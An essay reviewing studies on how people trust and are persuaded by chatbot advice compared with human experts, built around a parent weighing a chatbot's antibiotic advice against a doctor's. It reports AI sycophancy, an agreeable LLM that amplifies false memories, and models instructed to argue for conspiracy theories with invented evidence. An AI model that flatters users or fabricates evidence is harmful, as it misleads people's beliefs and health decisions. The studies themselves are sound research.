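The parent asked for something closer to ordinary advice than to the persuasion that debaters and canvassers attempt. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot's advice with a person's. Some of the 572 participants acted as advisers. The others each had a chance of winning £97 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, a 2026 model, some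 discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

People much preferred the chatbot to the human advisers. They rated it as much more rational (*d* = 0.98) and trustworthy (*d* = 0.92), and its advice as much more convincing (*d* = 0.91). The chatbot wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the advisers, and was far more likely to give reasons for its recommendation.

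Yet people who had talked to the chatbot gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those with a human adviser and £30.40 for those with none. These differences could all be due to chance. Because the groups were small, the study could have missed an effect of several pounds, but nothing suggests an influence as large as the ratings would imply.

The most likely reason is that the chatbot and the human advisers recommended similar donations. When they suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. Similar recommendations will probably lead to similar donations, however much people prefer one adviser to the other. On its own, the same model gave away the full £97 in all 20 of the researchers' trials. Maier and colleagues think it suggested less in conversation because it accommodated the user's point of view.

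The chatbot affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations about charity, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never openly challenged anyone, and the humans did so in only 3% of conversations. This is an example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, although a decision about charity has no correct answer. Users who thought their adviser agreed with them tended to find the adviser less manipulative, whether it was a chatbot or a person.

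A high rating may partly mean that the adviser agreed with the user. If the parent already leans towards antibiotics, a chatbot that confirms this will seem trustworthy without having changed the parent's mind. The chatbot's answer may still matter later, though the study did not test this, because the parent now has 500 words of reasons for a view that used to be a hunch.

The Save the Children experiment showed that a chatbot can change donations when instructed to raise money, but the chatbot in this experiment was instructed only to give advice and stay on the subject. The human advisers were fellow participants with no expertise in charity, and more than a third of the people they advised doubted that they were human. The preference for the chatbot held among those who had no such doubt. But the human advisers were strangers who each typed about 65 words, so the preference is weak evidence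 of how the chatbot would have rated against a doctor.

### The same words with a different label

A patient who hears a doctor's advice also knows the doctor's title, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Researchers can separate them by showing everyone the same AI-written text and changing only the stated author.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. Half the participants were told they were talking to an AI and half to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. There was no detectable difference between the two groups, or when the AI was made to sound more human.

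However, calling the chatbot an "expert" was a weak way to test the effect of a human label. In comments at the end, only 45% of the people told they were talking to an expert clearly described a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The results were similar when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

In 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy and attributed it to an expert AI, a human policy expert or nobody (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. Those attributed to the AI moved it about one point less than those attributed to the human expert, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The researchers deliberately chose issues that few people feel strongly about.

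Two other experiments found that the label does matter. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief talked with GPT-4o, which was presented as ChatGPT, an expert on the subject or a fellow survey respondent. All three versions reduced certainty, and 29% of people switched to the accurate belief. The expert label worked better than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label did not. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, concludes from this study that people still prefer to hear from a human expert. However, the reported comparisons are with the fellow-respondent label, so they don't directly show that the expert label worked better than the ChatGPT label.

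The results that conflict most clearly with those of Boissin's team come from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). In this study, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by nearly 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. They also saw the supposed person as more neutral. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine.

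The supposed person was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, so expertise can't explain the difference. Part of the difference may exist because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and who may have been the more sceptical participants. If none of those 87 had changed their minds, including them would have reduced the human label's advantage from almost 6 points to under 2.

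The four experiments together suggest that a human or expert label makes text somewhat more persuasive or has no effect. None found that people were more persuaded because they thought the text came from an AI. This counts against the idea that chatbots persuade mainly because people regard machines as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an LLM was less persuasive to people who had been warned that it was politically biased (*d* = −0.31 for the stronger version of the warning).

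Most of these texts gave accurate information. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. So labeling a text as AI-written doesn't seem to protect readers from false information either.

#### Advice that sounds right

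In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) varied both the labelled source of medical advice and the advice itself. In July 2025, 1,502 Americans read fictional conversations in which someone asked about eating eggs with high cholesterol or going to hospital with chest discomfort. The conversations attributed the answer to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Some people read advice that matched common expectations, such as going straight to the emergency department. Others read advice that sounded wrong but was accurate for the case, such as treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

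On a five-point credibility scale, the human nurse's advice scored 3.53, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, so being intuitive made about as much difference as coming from a human. Being intuitive made more difference when people rated, on a four-point scale, whether the patient should follow the advice. Intuitive advice scored 0.28 points higher than counterintuitive advice, while the human nurse's advice scored about 0.15 points higher than the two AIs'.

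Counterintuitive advice also lost more credibility when more was at stake, 0.48 points for chest discomfort compared with 0.20 for eggs. This is a problem for the doctor treating the earache, because "your child has an infection, so let's wait" sounds less intuitive than "your child has an infection, so she needs antibiotics." The doctor's title should restore some of that credibility. But these participants were judging short written advice to a fictional patient, and a frightened parent might give the title more or less weight.

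People who were sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent than others did, though the correlation was weak (.18) and the researchers hadn't predicted it. Ratings of ChatGPT showed no such link.

### Who is more often right

How often a chatbot is right, compared with an expert, depends on the task and on who is typing.

When given a complete written case, current AI systems match or beat doctors on many tests. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-DxO system diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians in a peer-reviewed simulation and ordered cheaper tests. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that it scored 83% on complex cases. But MAI-DxO is a specialised diagnostic system, not the chatbot a parent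 would open in the evening.

General chatbots also do well. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found no significant difference between GPT-5, a 2025 model, and physicians in several comparisons of their advice. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers to health questions from Reddit, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another 2025 model, scored better than users tagged as physicians on everything except references. However, a doctor's unpaid Reddit reply is not comparable to a consultation, and one of GPT-5's weaker areas was recognising uncertainty, which is also where the earache answer went wrong.

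In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with an LLM. But when the LLM disagreed with a physician's correct answer, the physician abandoned that answer about a third of the time. Physicians resisted wrong advice in 92% of cases when it had no citation, and only 35% when it came with a supporting one. A parent without medical training is probably even less likely to spot such an error unaided.

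#### In the hands of the public

An LLM that does well on written cases doesn't necessarily do as well when people use it at home. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some had an LLM to help. The others used whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

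| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an LLM had 76% higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with one, and did about equally well at choosing what to do. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. Two users described symptoms of a bleed in the brain in very similar words, but the LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

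The three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. A newer chatbot might ask for the missing details, which would remove part of the problem. The study also found that people failed to use correct advice from a chatbot, which is the opposite of believing whatever it writes.

A chatbot's score also depends on how researchers test it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 60 cases, varying the wording of the question and the required form of the answer. Some of the failures that researchers had attributed to the models in earlier tests depended on the format. Error rates from a multiple-choice test, whether high or low, may therefore not apply to an ordinary conversation.

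Users can't easily judge accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated the medical answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude almost equally highly. Among ChatGPT's answers, the laypeople found those that five physicians considered more accurate harder to understand. The sample is tiny, but the second result is plausible because an accurate answer often needs more qualifications.

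Studies seem to disagree about whether people trust medical advice more from an AI or from a clinician. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study in which people often trusted AI advice more, even when the AI was wrong. But *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, reports experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* suggests a way to reconcile these findings: people rate AI medical advice highly as long as they don't know that an AI wrote it. The parent knows the explanation came from a chatbot, which should help the doctor.

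The doctor also has an advantage because the question is about treatment. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options, the task the chatbot in the example got wrong. The chatbot also had only what the parent could type, not the kind of complete written case on which AI systems match or beat doctors.

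## What happens to a belief formed with a chatbot, over time and after a correction

The parent got the chatbot's answer the night before the doctor's and might act on either one days later. A few studies followed people beyond a single session or had someone contradict the AI. These come closest to testing whether a belief from a chatbot persists.

### How much fades without a correction

Opinions that people form with an AI weaken even if nobody tries to correct them. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the British political experiments for their opinions again one month after their conversations with GPT-4o, and found that 36% to 42% of the original shift remained.

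In the later contest between AIs and human persuaders, both effects had mostly disappeared after five to ten months. The AIs kept at least as large a share of their effect as the humans did, although Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect it to fade faster. Opinions tend to last longer when people have thought them through, and the AIs' long, rapid messages left little time to argue back. Still, so little of either effect remained that the comparison can't show that opinions formed with an AI are especially durable.

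Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, had people talk with an LLM about the financial misconception they held most strongly. On a scale from −100 to 100, belief in the misconception fell about 30 points further than belief in a neutral statement they also discussed, and the change was still there ten days later. Most people ended up near neutral rather than rejecting the misconception.

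In that experiment, the LLM was instructed to correct people. Ross and colleagues also tested an LLM instructed only to discuss the misconception, which is closer to how an ordinary chatbot behaves. Average belief hardly changed, but 27.6% of people moved at least five points further toward the misconception, compared with 10.8% of those who did an unrelated task. Having people write out their own reasons without an LLM had about half as large an effect. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o for its view of the same misconceptions, it sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed, so some people had probably talked with a chatbot that endorsed their mistake.

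*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that people's moral views were still shifted two weeks after they had talked with an LLM that favoured either duties or consequences. The shift towards duties had partly faded. The shift towards consequences showed no detectable fading, but each group had only about 60 people. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett (2025) found that an AI conversation initially reduced misconceptions about psychology more than a textbook passage did, and recommended repeating the lesson at intervals to maintain the advantage.

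### False memories

A chatbot can also change what people remember seeing. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery at a shop. Most then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which were misleading. One was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot.

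Some people answered on a form, some answered a chatbot that followed a script, and others answered an LLM instructed to agree with them. When someone accepted that there was a car, the LLM praised the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces. Everyone then answered more questions about the video, and did so again a week later.

| False memories on the five misleading points | Straight afterwards | A week later |
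|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| LLM that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot and the LLM asked the same questions, so the difference in their effects came from the LLM's replies. False memories in the LLM group did not decline over the week, as Chan and colleagues emphasise, but people who had never seen a misleading question made nearly twice as many errors after a week as they had at first, presumably because they had forgotten parts of the video. The gap between the two groups narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16, so the LLM's effect did fade. People in the LLM group were still more confident in their false memories than people who had seen no misleading questions.

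A related experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, compared talking with a chatbot to reading a summary. The misleading chatbot caused the most false memories, while the effect of the misleading summary was too small to distinguish from chance. People who talked with the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their accurate memories than people who received honest information.

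Both experiments tested memory for details of a video or a text. A parent who remembers that the doctor "said it might spread", when only the chatbot said so, would be making a different kind of error, about who said it. Neither experiment tested whether a correction removes a false memory.

### An AI that argued for conspiracy theories

The most direct test of a correction comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. An LLM was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments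 it was allowed to invent evidence.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to refuse almost nothing. People's belief in their theory started at an average of 55. It rose by 13.6 points (interval 12.2 to 15.1) when the LLM argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, so the LLM misled people about as well as it informed them. Very large changes were more common toward the truth. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

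The researchers then corrected everyone whom the LLM had tried to mislead. Participants read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and had to confirm that they understood this. Next they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead. It rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

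Later experiments found the same result. With the ordinary GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4 after the correction, again ending below where it started. One participant's belief in that experiment rose from 49 to 99 after hearing the case for chemical spraying, then fell to 10 after the correction.

The fourth experiment used four newer models, released between mid-2025 and early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow its instructions and argued against the theories, which lowered belief by 14.0 points. Correction reversed the misleading AIs' effect here too. The researchers also gave a corrective conversation to people who had heard the case against their theory, and those people remained sceptical, so the correction didn't simply reverse the previous AI's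 effect.

In the first two experiments, a conversation of about five minutes created a false belief, and a second conversation removed it. This is strong evidence that not every belief formed with an AI is hard to correct.

#### Did the false arguments leave a trace?

Belief ended lower than it began, but that doesn't rule out a continued influence effect. The correction also gave people new reasons to doubt the theory, so it would probably have lowered belief even among people who had not been misled. The results for people who heard only the case against their theory give some idea of how far belief would have fallen.

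| Change in belief from the start (points) | GPT-4o without safeguards | Ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the case against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| Heard the case for it | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Heard the case for it, then the correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |

Belief ended about 6 points higher in one experiment, and about 10 in the other, among people who had both conversations than among people who heard only the case against. That gap could be a lasting effect of the false arguments. It could also arise because the AI correcting them rebutted only particular false claims, while the AI making the case against attacked the whole theory. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same correction to people who had never been misled.

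Costello and colleagues asked people directly about their beliefs, so they may also have missed effects that indirect questions would have picked up. In the warehouse-fire experiments, the paint influenced answers to indirect questions much more than answers to direct questions about the cause.

#### Did people prefer the misleading AI?

In the first experiment, participants seemed to prefer the misleading AI to the one that argued against the theory. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the other AI's, and scored it higher for telling them something new (6.15 compared with 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. The two AIs seemed equally unbiased to them. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them, and people tend to give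 higher ratings to advisers who agree with them. The ratings in the second experiment were much the same.

The paper also combines all four experiments in one analysis, with the opposite result. The AI that argued against the theory scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on a composite of argument strength, new information, collaboration and impartiality, and participants trusted AI slightly more after talking with it. Costello and colleagues don't reconcile this with their earlier figures, and in their abstract and discussion they mention only the preference for the misleading AI.

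Both results could be correct if people in the last two experiments strongly preferred the AI that argued against the theory. The combined analysis also left out conversations in which the AI had not followed its instructions and, unlike the simple comparisons, may have adjusted for the number of falsehoods. For now, the preference for the misleading AI is a finding about two experiments with GPT-4o, not a general one.

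### How a doctor's correction differs

The correction in these experiments was close to ideal. It came within minutes, from a corrector who had read the whole original conversation, addressed the false claims one at a time, and disclosed that the first AI had been told to mislead. The doctor who sees the girl with the earache has none of these advantages.

The delay before a correction may matter least. Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis found that late corrections work less well, but the belief also weakens in the meantime. If it fades as political opinions do, less than half of it would be left to correct after a month. A one-night delay probably makes little difference either way, though it gives the parent time to repeat the chatbot's reasoning to a partner.

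Not having seen the conversation could be a bigger handicap for the doctor. She doesn't know that the parent has read about infection spreading to the bone, so she doesn't mention it. Even if she had the transcript, she would find few false statements in it. The misleading AIs sometimes relied on true statements too. In the quarter of conversations where the unrestricted GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7 points, because the AI had selected true facts that suggested a false conclusion. Someone correcting an explanation like that has fewer false claims to rebut, and also has to explain why the true ones don't support the conclusion.

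Revealing the deception probably helped, because it gave people a good reason to discard everything the AI had told them, whereas the doctor can only say that the chatbot was mistaken. However, the students in the firefighter experiments also learned that their evidence was invented, and they mostly kept their beliefs. The detailed rebuttal may have helped more than the disclosure, but nobody has tested the two separately. Participants also confirmed in writing that an AI had probably misled them, which could have shown them which answer the researchers now expected.

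Because participants were uncertain at the start, the result is more relevant to the parent, who had no view about ear infections before asking the chatbot, than to someone who used a chatbot to support a long-held belief.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested a simpler correction, a message telling people that an AI-written article they had read was misleading. People relied less on the article in their reasoning after seeing this message. Warning them beforehand that AI is an unreliable source lowered their trust in AI generally but did not significantly reduce their reliance on the article. The warning and the correction worked best together, and the difference between using only the warning and using only the correction could have been due to chance.

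### A chatbot's mistake, corrected by "Dr. Kerry"

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) came closest to having an expert correct a chatbot, although the expert was also a chatbot. Its 120 participants made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which then told them something false about health. The two false claims were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants got a correction from a web page, Drew or the expert chatbot, Dr. Kerry.

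All three corrections clearly worked. Belief in the false claim fell by 3.00 points on a seven-point scale after Dr. Kerry's correction, 2.79 after Drew's and 2.61 after the web page's. These differences could easily be due to chance, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest advantage for any of them.

The corrections differed in how they affected Drew's reputation. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of Drew's expertise showed the same pattern. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoids damage to the chatbot's credibility. But they measured credibility only at the end, so the experiment shows that Drew was more credible after correcting itself than after being corrected by another source, but not whether it was less credible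 than before the mistake.

Some comments suggest that an outside correction can make a chatbot's friendliness a reason to distrust it. One participant felt that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a wish to lie. People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew made the correction, but not when Dr. Kerry or the web page did. That pattern comes from a few dozen people and needs to be replicated.

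The study also can't show that the corrected beliefs came from the chatbot. Sen and Lee picked common misconceptions and didn't ask participants what they believed until after Drew had stated those misconceptions, so many participants may have believed the claim about iron in spinach since childhood. The experiment took about half an hour, and nobody checked whether the corrections lasted.

### When an AI and a professional disagree

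People in the studies above learned that the AI was wrong, but the parent learns only that the doctor disagrees with the chatbot, and has to decide which to believe.

In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. All read a radiologist's report, and most also read one from an AI that analyses images. When the two reports disagreed, one described a 7-millimetre spot with a 1% to 2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. The other described a 9-millimetre spot with a 5% to 15% risk and recommended more tests immediately.

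| | Chose what the radiologist recommended |
|---|---|
| Radiologist only | 63.0% |
| AI and radiologist agreed | 63.3% |
| Radiologist wanted more testing than the AI | 64.5% |
| Radiologist wanted less testing than the AI | 47.9% |

The radiologist lost support for contradicting the AI only when she recommended doing less. People who saw her do this also rated her lower as a provider, at 6.82 out of 10 compared with 7.45 when there was no AI. The effect was strongest among people who generally want as much medical care as possible. People who prefer to avoid treatment did not reward her for recommending less.

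The doctor treating the earache is in the same position, because the chatbot recommends antibiotics now and she recommends waiting. The experiment suggests that some parents will reject her advice because the chatbot disagrees, although more than a third of participants rejected the radiologist's advice to wait even when no AI had contradicted it. The experiment doesn't show that people defer to AI in particular, because Madanay and colleagues had no group in which a second radiologist disagreed with the first. A human who reported a larger spot might have had the same effect. Asking for more tests when two readers disagree about cancer also isn't obviously a mistake.

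A study led by Penn State researchers looked at how an AI's disagreement with a doctor affects people's view of the doctor. In the study, 135 American adults discussed everyday stress online with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed (Tutella, 2026, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*).

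When the assistant agreed, people found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they thought the medical question was more uncertain and the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like, and the effect on uncertainty was especially strong among those who consider machines more accurate and objective than people.

Dr. Alex was a chatbot playing a doctor, so the study compared one AI with another. The researchers thought it impractical to have human doctors treat every participant the same way. The impression of laziness may also depend on the doctor having asked an AI for help, which the girl's doctor didn't do. The researchers recommend that doctors explain why the AI might disagree, for instance because its data came mostly from patients unlike this one. For the earache, the doctor could say that the chatbot hadn't seen the eardrum.

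#### Patients who asked a chatbot before a real appointment

The only large study with human doctors took place in a Chinese public hospital in June 2025. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments and compared them with other patients of the same doctors. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot came before the doctor, as in the earache example, but the illnesses and prescriptions were real.

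The chatbot mostly advised the opposite of what the parent read. It attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and recommended them without reservation in 7.8%, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. A patient who trusted this chatbot over a doctor who was quick to prescribe antibiotics might well have been right.

Offering patients a chatbot lowered the share who received any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. The changes were largest among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and largely absent among those who insisted on their own authority. Some doctors who disagreed with the chatbot therefore seem to have moved towards its view, which can't happen in laboratory experiments where the correction is fixed.

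Patients with access to the chatbot were also less likely to say they would follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5% of those who answered a survey, compared with 90% of those without access). Yet they bought their prescribed drugs and completed their tests about as often as the other patients. Doctors who saw patients with chatbot access also reported lower adherence, but the purchases and completed tests are better evidence than what patients or doctors reported.

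The survey result is also hard to accept as reported. Only 17% of patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If those users caused the whole 5.5-point drop, nearly a third of them must have changed their intentions, unless they were much more likely than other patients to answer the survey.

Chen and colleagues followed the patients for several months. Between October and December, those who had been offered the chatbot were again as likely as others to get a prescription, but their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. That difference was marginally significant, and patients may have gone on asking other chatbots. The study did not record what patients believed or whether the doctor and the chatbot had disagreed, so it can't show how often a doctor changed a patient's mind.

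### The experiment that is missing

No experiment appears to have tested whether a human expert can correct a belief from a chatbot a day or more after it formed. The conspiracy experiments measured the correction of a false belief, but an AI gave the correction, and did so immediately. The hospital case involved human doctors, but nobody measured beliefs. Neither compared sources, so neither can show that a chatbot's false explanation is harder to correct than a leaflet's.

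A suitable experiment would use a false health claim that few people have heard and that does little harm if believed for a week. Some participants would discuss it with a chatbot, some would read a leaflet with the same false explanation, and some would get neither. A week later, a doctor who had not seen what they read would correct half of each group in a two-minute video call. Everyone would rate the claim before and after the explanation, just before and after the call, and a month later. They would also answer indirect questions, such as what they would cook for a relative with a particular illness.

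People who received only the correction would show how low belief falls when there is no false explanation to overcome, a comparison the conspiracy experiments lacked. The researchers would also need to pilot the leaflet and adjust it until it raised belief about as much as the chatbot did, so that both groups started the doctor's call with similarly strong beliefs.

Such a study would be expensive. Suppose that belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that a doctor's correction lowers them by 5 points less when the belief came from a chatbot than when it came from a leaflet. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 780 people in each of four groups (chatbot or leaflet, corrected or not), or roughly 3,100 in all, plus those who read nothing. Adjusting for people's earlier ratings would reduce the number somewhat. Without this adjustment,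 doctors would spend more than 50 hours on calls to the chatbot and leaflet groups alone. The researchers would also have to leave people with a false belief about their health for a week, which an ethics committee might reasonably question.

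## Repeated use and going back to the chatbot after a correction

In most of the experiments described so far, the correction came last, and participants couldn't ask the AI to respond to it. But if the girl is still in pain on the evening after the appointment, the parent can open the chatbot again and ask whether the doctor was right.

Because the chatbot is always available, the parent can go back to it after the doctor's correction. Each new answer may repeat the case for antibiotics, and repetition makes claims seem slightly truer. The parent can also raise the doctor's argument as an objection and read a reply that the doctor isn't there to answer. That reply is then the most recent advice the parent has when deciding what to do. Going back can help or hurt the doctor's case, depending on what the chatbot writes the second time.

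### Patients who ask again after an appointment

In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients in China keep diaries of their health questions for four weeks, then interviewed them. Some patients went back to a chatbot after seeing a doctor. If its answer matched the doctor's advice, they felt surer of that advice and followed it. If the answer differed, they compared the two and sometimes challenged the doctor. One woman's doctor had recommended red-light and ozone therapy for an infection, and she got a warning from a chatbot that more than one seven-day round could damage the tissue. She decided to stop after one round, and her doctor accepted this. Another patient, whose doctor wanted to schedule surgery that same day, insisted on time to talk to her family and consult the chatbot.

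A patient with a perforated eardrum had an experience more like the parent's. A chatbot told her that her ear problem might affect the cranial nerves, and she went straight to hospital for an examination. She complained that it had made her condition sound very serious. But a chatbot also gave her a list of symptoms that helped. She described them to a doctor, who looked again and confirmed a middle-ear infection.

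Of the 587 diary entries that recorded a consultation, 478 involved only a chatbot, 80 both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 only a clinician. Patients also used a chatbot in 73% of the entries in which they consulted a clinician. These figures probably overstate ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues recruited people who already used LLMs, gave them a list of tools, and paid them $1.50 per entry, but only for entries that recorded a consultation. Asking a chatbot was the easiest way to earn the money. Appointments in large Chinese hospitals are also very short, which leaves patients with more unanswered questions.

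One patient with a knee problem liked that she could go into great detail with the chatbot without worrying that anyone would dismiss her question, whereas some doctors seemed impatient. But she also complained that the chatbot's advice often contradicted what it had told her the day before.

### The ear infection in odds

A worked example shows how a second visit to the chatbot could undo the doctor's correction. All the numbers in it are invented.

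The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A parent who thinks it 20% likely that the girl needs antibiotics today has odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simple in this form:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

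Suppose the chatbot gives five reasons for antibiotics, and the parent treats each as independent evidence that doubles the odds that the child needs them. The doctor's verdict then divides the odds by 10. In the evening the parent asks the chatbot again, gets an agreeable answer, and takes it as tripling the odds. The last column of the table shows a parent who realises the five reasons come from one source and counts them as one piece of evidence.

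| | Counts five reasons | Counts one source |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking anyone | 0.25 (20%) | 0.25 (20%) |
| After the chatbot's explanation | 8 (89%) | 0.5 (33%) |
| After the doctor's verdict | 0.8 (44%) | 0.05 (5%) |
| After asking the chatbot again | 2.4 (71%) | 0.15 (13%) |

The first parent's larger mistake is double counting. Five reasons in one reply are much weaker evidence than five doctors who examined the girl separately and all recommended antibiotics, because a model that had wrongly concluded that she needed them could still have produced all five reasons. Some of the reasons may not be evidence at all. For example, bacteria grow in the fluid behind the eardrum in many children who recover without treatment, so that fact is hardly evidence for or against antibiotics. But counting all five reasons as one could give them too little weight if some rest on separate evidence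 about this girl.

The second mistake is to treat agreement as evidence without asking how easily the chatbot agrees. Its answer should triple the odds only if the chatbot is three times as likely to recommend antibiotics when the girl needs them as when she doesn't, say 90% of the time versus 30%. If it agrees with worried parents 90% of the time when they are right and 75% of the time when they are wrong, its agreement should multiply the odds by only 1.2, which would raise the first parent's estimate from 44% to 49%, not 71%. If it always agreed, its agreement would be no evidence. Disagreement from a chatbot that usually agrees is stronger evidence. With the same figures, it would multiply the odds by 0.4 and lower the parent's estimate from 44% to 24%.

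The result depends heavily on how much the parent trusts the doctor. If the doctor's verdict divided the odds by 100 instead of 10, even the confidence of the parent who counted five reasons would fall to 7%. The example also doesn't show that the chatbot made the belief resistant to correction, since the doctor's verdict divides the odds by 10 in both columns.

### Rational users and agreeable chatbots

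The first parent reasons badly, but two mathematical models suggest that even a perfectly rational user can go wrong with a sycophantic chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine a user who has seen some evidence, *d₀*, and holds several hypotheses with different degrees of belief. The user picks one of them, *h\**, with a probability equal to that degree of belief, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and replies with examples drawn from reality. As these accumulate, the user comes to favour whichever hypothesis fits reality best. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example, *d₁*, from what would be likely if *h\** were true. The user doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule as usual. For any hypothesis *h*, Batista and Griffiths proved that

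average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

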